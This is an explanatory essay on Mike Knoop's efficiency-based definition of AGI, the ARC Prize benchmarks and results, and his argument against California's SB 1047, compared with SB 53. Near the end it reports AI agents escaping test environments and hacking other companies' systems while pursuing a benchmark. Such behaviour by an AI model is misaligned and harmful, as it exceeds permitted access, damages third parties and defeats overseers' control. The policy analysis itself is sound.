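# Mike Knoop on AI policy and the definition of AGI

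## Who Mike Knoop is and how he defines AGI

Mike Knoop is an American software entrepreneur who co-founded the automation company Zapier. Since 2024 he has argued that governments and AI companies are acting on a mistaken idea of how close artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. AGI means AI with general rather than narrow ability, and people disagree about what counts as general. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many in the industry expected them to become AGI as companies gave them more data and computing power. Knoop thought this would not be enough, and he wanted a definition of AGI precise enough to test that expectation.

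His views on policy depend on that definition. In a June 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he argued that definitions let people build benchmarks, or standard tests, which let a society measure progress and set goals. Regulators should then decide based on what systems can and cannot do. He called the usual case for early regulation a "mythical story" about superintelligence that people had reasoned their way to without empirical evidence. He believed AGI still needed new ideas, so rules written in advance would cut off good futures too early, and he objected to bills such as California's SB 1047 for this reason. But his opposition to early rules also involves a judgment about risk, which the benchmark cannot settle. Someone could accept Knoop's definition and his reading of the scores and still want rules in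 place before the capability arrives.

### From Zapier to the ARC Prize

Knoop launched Zapier with Wade Foster and Bryan Helmig at a Startup Weekend in Columbia, Missouri, in 2011, according to Deep Tech Week's profile *Mike Knoop*. Zapier connects other companies' software so that one program can start tasks in another, and most of its customers are not programmers. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview from the day the ARC Prize launched, Knoop told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by 2022 he was running product and engineering, or "half the company".

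In January 2022, Google researchers published the chain-of-thought paper, which showed that LLMs solve more multi-step problems when they write out the intermediate steps. Knoop had already presented OpenAI's GPT-3 to his colleagues and thought he knew what such systems could do. The result shook him enough that he left the executive team and went back to being an individual researcher alongside Helmig. He wanted to know whether the field was on a path to AGI, partly for Zapier's sake and partly out of curiosity.

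The search led him back to François Chollet, then a Google researcher known for creating Keras, a neural network library. In 2019 Chollet had published a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Knoop had heard him explain it on a podcast in 2020, found it interesting and put it aside. When he came back to it, he expected scores to have risen as they had on other benchmarks, which were climbing to human level faster each year. ARC scores had risen only from about 20% in 2020 to 39% by the time he spoke to Sequoia Capital.

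He also found that, of the researchers and friends he asked around the San Francisco Bay Area, about nine in ten knew who Chollet was, but only one or two in ten had heard of the ARC benchmark, and perhaps half of those were thinking of a different test with the same name. Early in 2024 he flew to meet Chollet, brought his own ideas for solving the puzzles, and asked why so few people knew about the benchmark. Chollet said, and repeated to Patel, that researchers gather around benchmarks where someone has already made progress, and nobody had made much on ARC.

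In June 2024 Knoop and Chollet launched the ARC Prize, a competition with a pool of more than $1 million, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%, on condition that winners publish their code. On 8 January 2025, *ARC Prize Foundation* (Knoop and Chollet, 2025) announced a permanent organization, which ARC Prize describes as a non-profit that guides "researchers, industry, and regulators" toward AGI through benchmarks. A week later the two men announced Ndea, a research lab. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis* explains that Ndea combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which software writes a program to solve a given problem. Knoop therefore has a stake in whether bigger LLMs are enough to reach AGI, because Ndea would have little reason to exist if they were.

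### What the puzzles look like

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of colored grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets one more input grid and has to produce the output with every cell correct. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* illustrates the format with a toy task much smaller than the real ones. Each number stands for a color, and 0 is the background.

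| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

From the first example alone, the rule could be "paint everything color 1", but in the second example the grid fills with color 4. The rule "find the one colored cell and fill the grid with its color" fits all three examples. The test uses a new color, 8, and places the colored cell on the right instead of the left, where it was in every example. The solver has to judge that neither change matters and answer with a grid full of 8s.

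Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors, and people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but chains several rules together, so people take about 300 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the static grids with small turn-based games without instructions or a stated goal, and compares the number of moves a player needs with the number people need. AI systems have since done well on both. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the December 2026 results, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

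### Intelligence as the cost of a new skill

The puzzles came out of a definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence because a developer can buy it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, over a range of tasks, given what it started with and what it had to learn from. Stripped of its weights and subscripts, his formula comes to this:

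intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Priors are the information about the task that the system already had. Experience is the relevant new information it took in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the task's requirements that the training examples do not supply.

Here is an invented example. Programs A and B each solve 80 of the same 100 unfamiliar puzzles, a skill of 0.8. A's makers taught it with three examples, B's with three million puzzles from the same family. Suppose both began with priors of 0.1. A's three examples add 0.1 of experience and leave nearly everything to be worked out, so its generalization difficulty is 0.9. B's practice adds 0.9 and leaves a difficulty of only 0.1. A's result is 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 3.6. B's is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 1.0, or 0.08. The scores are equal and the intelligence differs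 by a factor of 45. (It does not differ by a factor of a million, because Chollet counts relevant new information, and the three-millionth puzzle of a family adds almost none.)

One real case was somewhat like B. In 2024, a small language model by Jack Cole scored about 35% on ARC, one of the best results. Chollet pointed out to Patel that Cole had trained it on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, whereas a five-year-old can do over half of the tasks without ever having seen one. But Cole's model also kept learning from each puzzle during the test, which Chollet thought was the interesting part. He said such a model gets 1 or 2% without that step.

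Nobody can compute the full formula for a real system, because it measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a thing, and no general method exists for finding that length. ARC is a workable substitute. Its tasks require only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is or how to count, and each gives just a few examples. If priors and experience really are that small, a percentage score can stand in for the ratio. The formula also has no term for computing power, which the contest rules limited separately. In 2024, entrants got one older graphics processor for 12 hours. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that without a limit, a system could try every possible program, whereas a person thinks of three to five candidate rules and checks them.

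Knoop illustrates the idea with games. He said programs had beaten people at chess, Go, poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, yet nobody could simply retrain one of those programs to win at another of the games. The engineers had to go "back to zero" with new algorithms, new data and often far more scale, whereas a person can learn a new card game in about an hour.

The claim that every game needs new inventions is too strong as a statement about engineering. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which its developers described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm, starting fresh on each. But it needed tens of millions of practice games, so the example holds up much better as a point about efficiency, which is what the definition concerns.

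Patel pressed Chollet on why efficiency should matter if a model whose training covers everything can do everything people can, however inefficiently it learned. Chollet answered that the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes daily, so no training set covers everything. His answer seems right for scientific discovery but less decisive for the many jobs in which next month's work resembles last month's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, raises a milder doubt. One speaker accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to it. Chollet himself did not present his definition as the only correct one.

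Knoop states it more flatly: "François defines AGI as the efficiency of acquiring new skills. That's it." Strictly, the 2019 formula defines intelligence, which comes in degrees, and sets no threshold for AGI. The Foundation later added one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and *ARC-AGI-3* widens this to acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Anyone who wants to use the definition in policy needs that threshold, since a regulator learns little from knowing only that a model is more efficient than last year's.

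### The two views Knoop rejects

In 2024, Knoop saw two schools of thought on defining AGI. One holds that nobody can define it and that people will know it when they see it. He thought this attitude kept AGI mythical, either frightening or magical, and left no way to tell whether it was getting nearer. Events in September 2026 gave his criticism some support. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition or a test.

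The other school uses the economic definition, which says AGI is a system that can do most of the economically valuable work that humans do. Knoop credited OpenAI with making it popular and thought the investor Vinod Khosla might have coined it. He did not object to it as a goal, but he argued that it measures the wrong thing, since a system might meet it through accumulated skill alone, and that it reflects what most people do for work more than it reflects general intelligence.

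He then conceded to Sequoia Capital that current model architectures "may be within spitting distance of it". About two weeks later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, he went further and said that "narrow AI that we already have today can accomplish that goal".

So when Knoop said AGI was far off, he did not mean that machines able to do most paid work were far off. How soon such machines will arrive may be the question that matters to a legislator worried about jobs or the misuse of a very skilled system, and on that question Knoop was closer to the optimists about LLMs than his slogans suggest. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him on that second podcast, said in his introduction that if a system is fast and cheap enough to compete with people, it will hardly matter in practice whether it got there by brute force.

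### Other definitions on offer

Researchers have proposed definitions that fall into neither of Knoop's two schools. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced a single threshold with levels, grading systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The lowest level, "emerging" AGI, already included ChatGPT. Under this scheme, the dispute over whether AGI had arrived in 2024 becomes largely a question of which level systems had reached.

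*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on the psychology of human intelligence to score a system on ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems and storing new long-term memories. The last two cover most of what Knoop treats as the whole of general intelligence, but they make up only a fifth of the score. A system that could retain nothing new might still, in principle, score 90%.

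## California's SB 1047 and regulating before the evidence

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February. According to Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, Wiener amended it substantially in August on industry advice and dropped a proposed new regulatory division. The legislature passed it at the end of that month, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Knoop and others had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did so on 29 September.

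### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Further training of a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. This kind of trigger, called a compute threshold, is attractive because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the threshold as roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

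The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other comparably serious harms. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could already get elsewhere.

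Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests for these harms. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause these harms and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million.

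In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, and he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

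Opponents of the bill picked up that last phrase, and a letter welcoming the veto, *a victory for innovation and open source*, quoted it in support of evidence-based regulation. But Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted proactive guardrails. His veto rejected this bill's design, and it only partly supports the view that governments should wait to regulate until they see what AI systems can do.

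### Knoop's objection

Knoop's name is fifth of 228 on an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. The signatories said they would welcome regulation "grounded in evidence and concretely making AI safer", but that the bill did not meet that standard. The letter shows that Knoop opposed the bill, but it does not mention AGI, so it does not show that his view of AGI was the reason.

TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025) links Knoop's argument about the bill to AGI. It is a machine-written summary of an interview he gave to the technology show TBPN in July 2025, so it gives the gist of his argument, not his exact words. According to the summary, he said that the bill relied on predictions of harm that ARC's results suggested were premature, and in particular that it assumed AGI would emerge from scaling up pretraining alone, that is, from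 giving a model's initial training more data and computing power.

This fits his complaint to Sequoia Capital, while the bill was before the legislature, that the catastrophe story was "not grounded in empirical evidence". A few weeks later, on The Cognitive Revolution, he called thinking about hypothetical futures "a very poor way to make policy decisions". He acknowledged the argument that the future risk might be high enough to justify a pause, but answered that without new ideas from students, labs and young people, the field might never reach a useful form of AGI.

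Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. SB 1047 made sense only if scaled-up pretraining was about to produce AGI, and the ARC results suggested it was not.
2. AGI will arrive in steps, and each step will give society time to see what the systems can do and respond.
3. Limits imposed before then would cut off research that might have led somewhere good.
4. So regulators should wait, look at what systems can and cannot do, and decide then.

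### Did the bill need AGI to be near?

Knoop was responding to a real part of the case for SB 1047, whose backers had very advanced AI in mind. The committee's analysis opened with a letter by current and former AI company employees that mentioned human extinction. The analysis also described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The harms described in the bill, however, could come from a model that isn't AGI by Knoop's definition. Someone planning a biological attack needs help from a system that is very good at biology, whether or not it can also learn unrelated skills quickly. The same is true of a cyberattack on a power grid. Knoop thought existing narrow AI could do most paid work, so he had no reason to assume that only AGI could be highly skilled at something harmful.

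Knoop's best reply is that the bill's threshold relied on the expectation about scaling. Drawing the line at 10^26 operations makes sense only if models above it are likely to be more dangerous than models below it, and in June 2024 nobody had seen a model above it. The committee acknowledged that models of that size "may end up being completely harmless". It thought GPT-4, which used about a tenth of the computation, was unlikely to be capable of causing a critical harm, though it didn't rule this out. The bill therefore depended on a forecast that more computation would bring more dangerous skill, which is a weaker forecast than the one Knoop attributed to it. Even if a model failed every ARC puzzle, that would not cast much doubt on the weaker forecast.

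### Cheap systems and the compute threshold

Knoop could have based a stronger objection on his definition of AGI. If general intelligence means learning efficiently from little data, the first AGI might need very little computation, and a law that covers only enormous training runs would not apply to it.

The 2024 ARC Prize rules gave entrants 12 hours on one P100 graphics processor, which has a peak of about 10^13 operations per second. That allows roughly 4 × 10^17 operations in total, and SB 1047's threshold is more than 200 million times higher. (The comparison is rough, because entrants could train their systems beforehand on other machines.) A system could therefore meet Knoop's idea of a breakthrough without coming anywhere near the law's threshold.

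As a partial remedy, the bill would have had a state agency update the compute figure every year from 2027. But only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost floor, so a dangerous system that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency did.

This is a good argument against relying on a compute threshold alone, and Newsom made a version of it, but it gives little reason to delay regulation. If almost anyone can build a small, dangerous system, regulators need another way to spot it and may have less time to act once it exists.

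The bill's $100 million training threshold also weakens Knoop's claim about lost futures. He told Sequoia Capital that the ARC breakthrough would probably come from an outsider, since most past entrants were individuals with backgrounds in fields such as physics, mechanical engineering or video games. The bill would not have applied to these people, because none of them was spending that much on a training run. It could have affected them indirectly by discouraging large developers from releasing models that outsiders build on.

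### Labenz's worry about small solvers

In his introduction on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz raised a different danger of small, efficient systems. Before language models dominated the field, safety theorists expected AI to be compact and very good at solving problems, with no understanding of what people value. Their standard example was the paperclip maximizer, a machine told to make paperclips that never learns when to stop. Language models have at least been trained on a vast amount of text about human values. Labenz guessed that a program able to solve ARC puzzles for one cent's worth of computing would be too small to contain an understanding of those values, and he worried about what it might do if given open-ended goals.

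Knoop expected such a program to serve first as a tool for developers, who would show it a few examples of what they wanted and get exact, reliable behavior. He thought it should usually stop and ask when an instruction was unclear, which Zapier had already tried to build into its bots. Labenz was not convinced that reliability and generalization were the same thing. He pointed out that when a human assistant gets an ambiguous request wrong, the assistant usually lacks context rather than intelligence.

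Labenz seems right about that, because a solver can find the exact rule behind three examples and still not know what its user left unsaid. He made clear that his worry is speculative, and he hoped the winner would be a hybrid in which a language model supplies the understanding of values and a search program solves the problems. Still, Knoop cannot easily dismiss the worry as hypothetical, because his prize was meant to bring about the kind of system Labenz described.

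### Does gradual progress favor waiting?

Knoop told Sequoia Capital that AGI would arrive as "a stair step of technology", with each system building on the last and plenty of "contact with reality". He said society would have time to decide where to use the technology and where not to. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the near future of AGI would be "really, really boring".

He gave an example from Zapier of how this is supposed to work. The company had an AI system that chose which Slack channel to post a message in, and it once posted a user's content in a channel shared with a partner company. Staff noticed, found it embarrassing, and added fixed rules limiting which channels the system could use.

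This is a sensible way to deal with misdirected messages, because the first failure does little harm and somebody notices it. SB 1047 dealt with harms where the first failure might kill large numbers of people. To prevent those, a regulator has to act before the harm occurs, on evidence such as a test result or a near miss.

Knoop objected to policy that relied on hypothetical futures, but his own forecast that AGI would arrive gradually is also hypothetical. When he told Labenz about his side project, an automated search for new AI architectures, Labenz remarked that success could set off a very rapid takeoff in capability. Knoop replied that the first use would likely be to make business software more accurate. That is a reasonable guess about the first product, but it does not address how large the next step in capability would be.

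Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, argued that gradual progress would strengthen the case for the bill, the opposite of Knoop's conclusion. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, wrote while the bill was on Newsom's desk. If AI became overwhelmingly powerful all at once, he argued, a law like SB 1047 would be "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". It would make the most difference if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond in stages, as they had with earlier technologies, and a modest early law would be one of those stages.

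Aaronson also argued that anyone who found it ridiculous that current models could cause serious harm should not mind making companies liable for such harm, since the liability would hardly ever matter.

SB 1047 was more than a liability law, because developers would have had to pay for plans, tests and audits even if nothing ever went wrong. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed the same *Open Letter* as Knoop, raised another objection. He argued that companies would protect themselves in court by copying one another's safety practices, and if the shared practice was bad, they would all fail together. The bill gave him some grounds for this, since a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how its safety plan compared with those of its competitors. This is probably the best reason to wait on Knoop's side of the debate because, if he is right,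 rules written early could make AI less safe as well as slower to improve.

According to the TBPN Digest summary, Knoop also said that societies respond better to fast, visible harms than to slow, creeping ones. This conflicts with waiting for evidence before regulating because, if he is right, people are most likely to respond too late to the kind of gradual change he expected.

### Acting on limited evidence

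The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the timing of regulation as a dilemma. Early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities jump suddenly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report in July 2025, when it was considering a successor to SB 1047.

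Knoop would have to reply that sudden jumps are unlikely, and that premature rules do harm nobody can see, because it consists of discoveries that never happen. The second point is fair, but it applies to any regulation at any time, so a legislature cannot use it to decide how much early regulation is too much.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose reducing the conflict by having governments avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later. That means reporting requirements, protected channels for whistleblowers, government capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock share some of Knoop's impatience with precaution, which they say offers little guidance on what to regulate. But they argue that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that starts only when the risks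 are unmistakable will probably be too late.

Someone on Knoop's side could object that the proposal assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, or that reporting duties tend to expand. The only reason for the tech industry's opposition to SB 1047 that made sense to Aaronson was a similar fear that any first law would lead to much harsher ones. He also pointed out that this objection would apply equally to any AI law.

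Knoop's approach depends on something like Winter and Bullock's program. A regulator without testers, incident reports or access to unreleased models can see only what companies choose to publish. Several of SB 1047's requirements, including the repeatable test records, the audits and the 72-hour reports, would have produced the evidence his approach needs.

### SB 53 and the events of 2026

California passed a law on frontier models a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, in autumn 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, in *Scaling Laws*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

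| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
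| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeats | $1 million |

SB 53 is more compatible with Knoop's argument than SB 1047 because it mostly requires companies to explain their safety practices. But it uses the same compute threshold, so it would miss the same low-compute systems.

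By the end of 2026, regulators had more to observe. In December, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked into other systems. In July, a host on TBPN (2026) had described a model that got into another company's systems without being told to: "It was literally just trying to solve a benchmark." If that is right, a frontier model had shown a problem Labenz feared from small solvers, pursuing a goal without knowing when to stop, and whatever it had learned about human values did not prevent this.

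These incidents meet Knoop's test for evidence because they show what systems can do and were observed rather than inferred from a theory of superintelligence. They fall short of SB 1047's definition of critical harm, which required mass casualties or enormous damage, but a regulator could learn from near misses like these before such a harm occurs.

SB 1047 and SB 53 treat near misses very differently. SB 1047 counted it as a safety incident when a covered model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. An escape from a test environment could well have qualified. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also trigger a report if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The legislature had narrowed several categories to actual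 harm in response to the bill's opponents. That was an odd choice for anyone who wants policy to follow the evidence, because reports of near misses are part of that evidence.

In December 2026, the publication Transformer described three major congressional proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of them is law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

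Knoop's 2024 test does not rule out all of these measures. Evaluators inside companies would examine what systems can and cannot do, and an approval requirement could meet the test if officials based each decision on tests of the model under review. The SAFE AI Act also contains the provision that fits worst, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and so restrict systems that nobody has yet built or examined. Yet most of the bill's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it, which is a long time to wait if the evidence already exists.

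## The ARC Prize's open-source rule and the closed frontier labs

Knoop feared that early regulation would cut off new ideas about AGI. He thought the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, were already doing this by no longer publishing their research. The ARC Prize was partly a response to this, and it requires winners to open-source their methods to receive the prize money. According to Best of AI's *Announcing ARC Prize* (2024), a summary of the launch announcement, the founders worried that AGI progress was becoming closed source and that researchers were losing interest in new architectures and algorithms.

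### Why Knoop objects to closed research

Knoop starts his argument with the history of language models. He told Sequoia Capital that they grew out of a six- or seven-year chain of research from Google to Jacobs University, back to Google and on to OpenAI, which was possible only because each group shared its work. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google built a neural network that turned one sequence of words into another, such as a sentence into its translation. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau of Jacobs University Bremen, working with researchers in Montreal, added attention, which lets a network use the relevant parts of the input as it produces its output. Google researchers built the transformer around attention in 2017. A year later, Alec Radford and others at OpenAI, where Sutskever then worked, trained a transformer on plain text and called it GPT.

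By 2024 the labs had become much more secretive. Knoop complained that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 had no technical detail, and that Google's paper on Gemini didn't explain how the model handled very long inputs. He blamed competition. Language models were making money, so the labs had something to protect, and it also suited them to persuade everyone else that scale was enough and that competing was pointless. He doubted that most labs believed this, since most were working on new ideas internally. But investors and researchers who did believe it would put their money and time into bigger language models, and fewer people would look for anything else. Progress would then depend on a handful of companies. Knoop told Patel that this was a bet on individual labs "and not the ecosystem", even though, in his view, the internet and open source had been the most powerful source of innovation ever.

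This matters so much to Knoop because he thinks AI is idea-constrained, meaning a lack of new ideas holds it back more than a lack of computing power. If scale were enough, secrecy would still concentrate power but would slow progress less.

The history is good evidence that publishing helps, but weaker evidence that a broad ecosystem does, because three of the four steps came from Google or OpenAI. Both companies could afford large experiments and at the time chose to publish them. Knoop's view of the labs' motives is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

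In the same conversation, Chollet made the much stronger claim that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", because it had caused frontier labs to stop publishing and had created hype that drew everyone to language models. He told Patel he thought progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016, when a thousand times fewer people worked on AI but explored more directions. Nobody can check that figure of 5-10 years, and Knoop, who called the secrecy "a little bit disappointing", didn't endorse it.

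Later events don't fit either man's account very well. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1 (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). Writing for ARC Prize (2025) a year later, Knoop ranked such systems "on par with the invention of LLMs". By his own reckoning, then, a lab that had stopped publishing its methods had produced one of the biggest advances in years. But OpenAI was building on open research, the chain-of-thought work that Google had published in 2022, and the idea soon became public when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025.

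### What the rules require

Knoop told Sequoia Capital that prizes work well only in the narrow range of cases where one person or a small team can find the missing idea and others can quickly check it and build on it. He thought ARC was one of these cases.

To claim the money, a team has to put reproducible code in the public domain. If a company beat the test in private, the contest would continue until someone published a reproducible solution. Because contestants usually keep their methods private during a contest, Knoop and Chollet also planned a break from December to February each year to share the best methods, so that everyone could build on them in the next round. They set aside $100,000 for progress in the first year, half of it for papers that explained an approach. In 2026, ARC Prize added mid-contest awards for open-source solutions to ARC-AGI-3, the first worth $37,500.

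Entries also have to run without internet access. Knoop said this was to prevent cheating and keep the hidden tasks from leaking. It also rules out closed models such as GPT-4o, which entrants can use only over the internet. Because entries can't depend on such models, a winning team can hand over everything its system needs to run.

The third restriction limits computing power. Knoop wanted it because the skill-acquisition definition is about efficiency. The organizers have relaxed the limit over time. Contests before 2024 allowed two to five hours on a graphics processor, and the 2024 contest allowed twelve. By 2026, entrants on ARC-AGI-2 had twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 processors for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026).

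Patel thought this limit might explain why Jack Cole's small model needed millions of practice puzzles, since the contest hardware couldn't run a much bigger model. If so, a rule meant to reward efficient learning was encouraging heavy practice before the contest, which the rule did not restrict.

The 85% target was based on human scores. Chollet said that average people had scored about 85% on the puzzles, but Patel pointed out that the people tested were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, who might not represent people in general.

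Knoop also wanted to know how well closed models could do, so the organizers put about $150,000 toward a second leaderboard that allowed them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already scored about 40% on the public tasks by getting GPT-4o to write thousands of small programs and keeping those that fit the examples. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that the organizers would publish the code for every solution they reproduced, which would make the methods public but not the closed models they used.

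The ARC Prize can persuade people to publish their solutions only if they value the money more than secrecy. In 2024, Cole's team, MindsAI, had the best score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its solution and so could not win. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. MindsAI did publish the next year, when it came third. The prize money was small by the industry's standards. Knoop had seen people online offer million-dollar jobs, twice the grand prize, to anyone who solved ARC, and a company that found a real route to AGI would have far more reason to keep it secret.

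### Three years of results

ARC Prize reported the 2024 figures below, and ARC Prize those for 2025. The 2026 figures, which cover two parallel contests, come from Faisal.

| Contest | Teams | Entries | Papers | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 | 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 | 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| 2026 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2; 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |

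The drop in 2025 reflects the switch to a harder test. On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored the 91.25% and won the first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3, but the $700,000 Grand Prize for that test remains unclaimed. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

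Knoop wanted more people to try new ideas. The number of papers is probably the best sign that they did, though a rough one, because AI tools had made code and papers much easier to produce by 2026.

For most of 2024, the small teams were ahead of the big labs on ARC-AGI-1. The ARChitects and Cole, whose models kept learning during the test, led until o3-preview overtook them in December.

On ARC-AGI-2, the small teams trailed the commercial models. The 2025 contest ended with a best score of 24.03%, and by early December, a month later, the top commercial model had reached 37.6%. In February 2026, a solver running outside the contest's limits reached 72.9% at about $39 per task, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Contest entries took most of another year to pass that score, but they were far cheaper to run. The 2025 winner had spent $0.20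 per task.

The scores were closer on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs scored 72.56%, higher than the 62.7% that ARC Prize had measured for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, in a test run that cost $26,000. But the two systems played different sets of hidden games, and by the time the contest results came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%.

### Whose models did the entrants use?

The contest's no-internet rule keeps out closed models, but entrants can still use models that large companies have released for download. For example, Nguyen and Trinh, a two-person team in Hanoi, tried both last year's winning solution and newer models from a large company.

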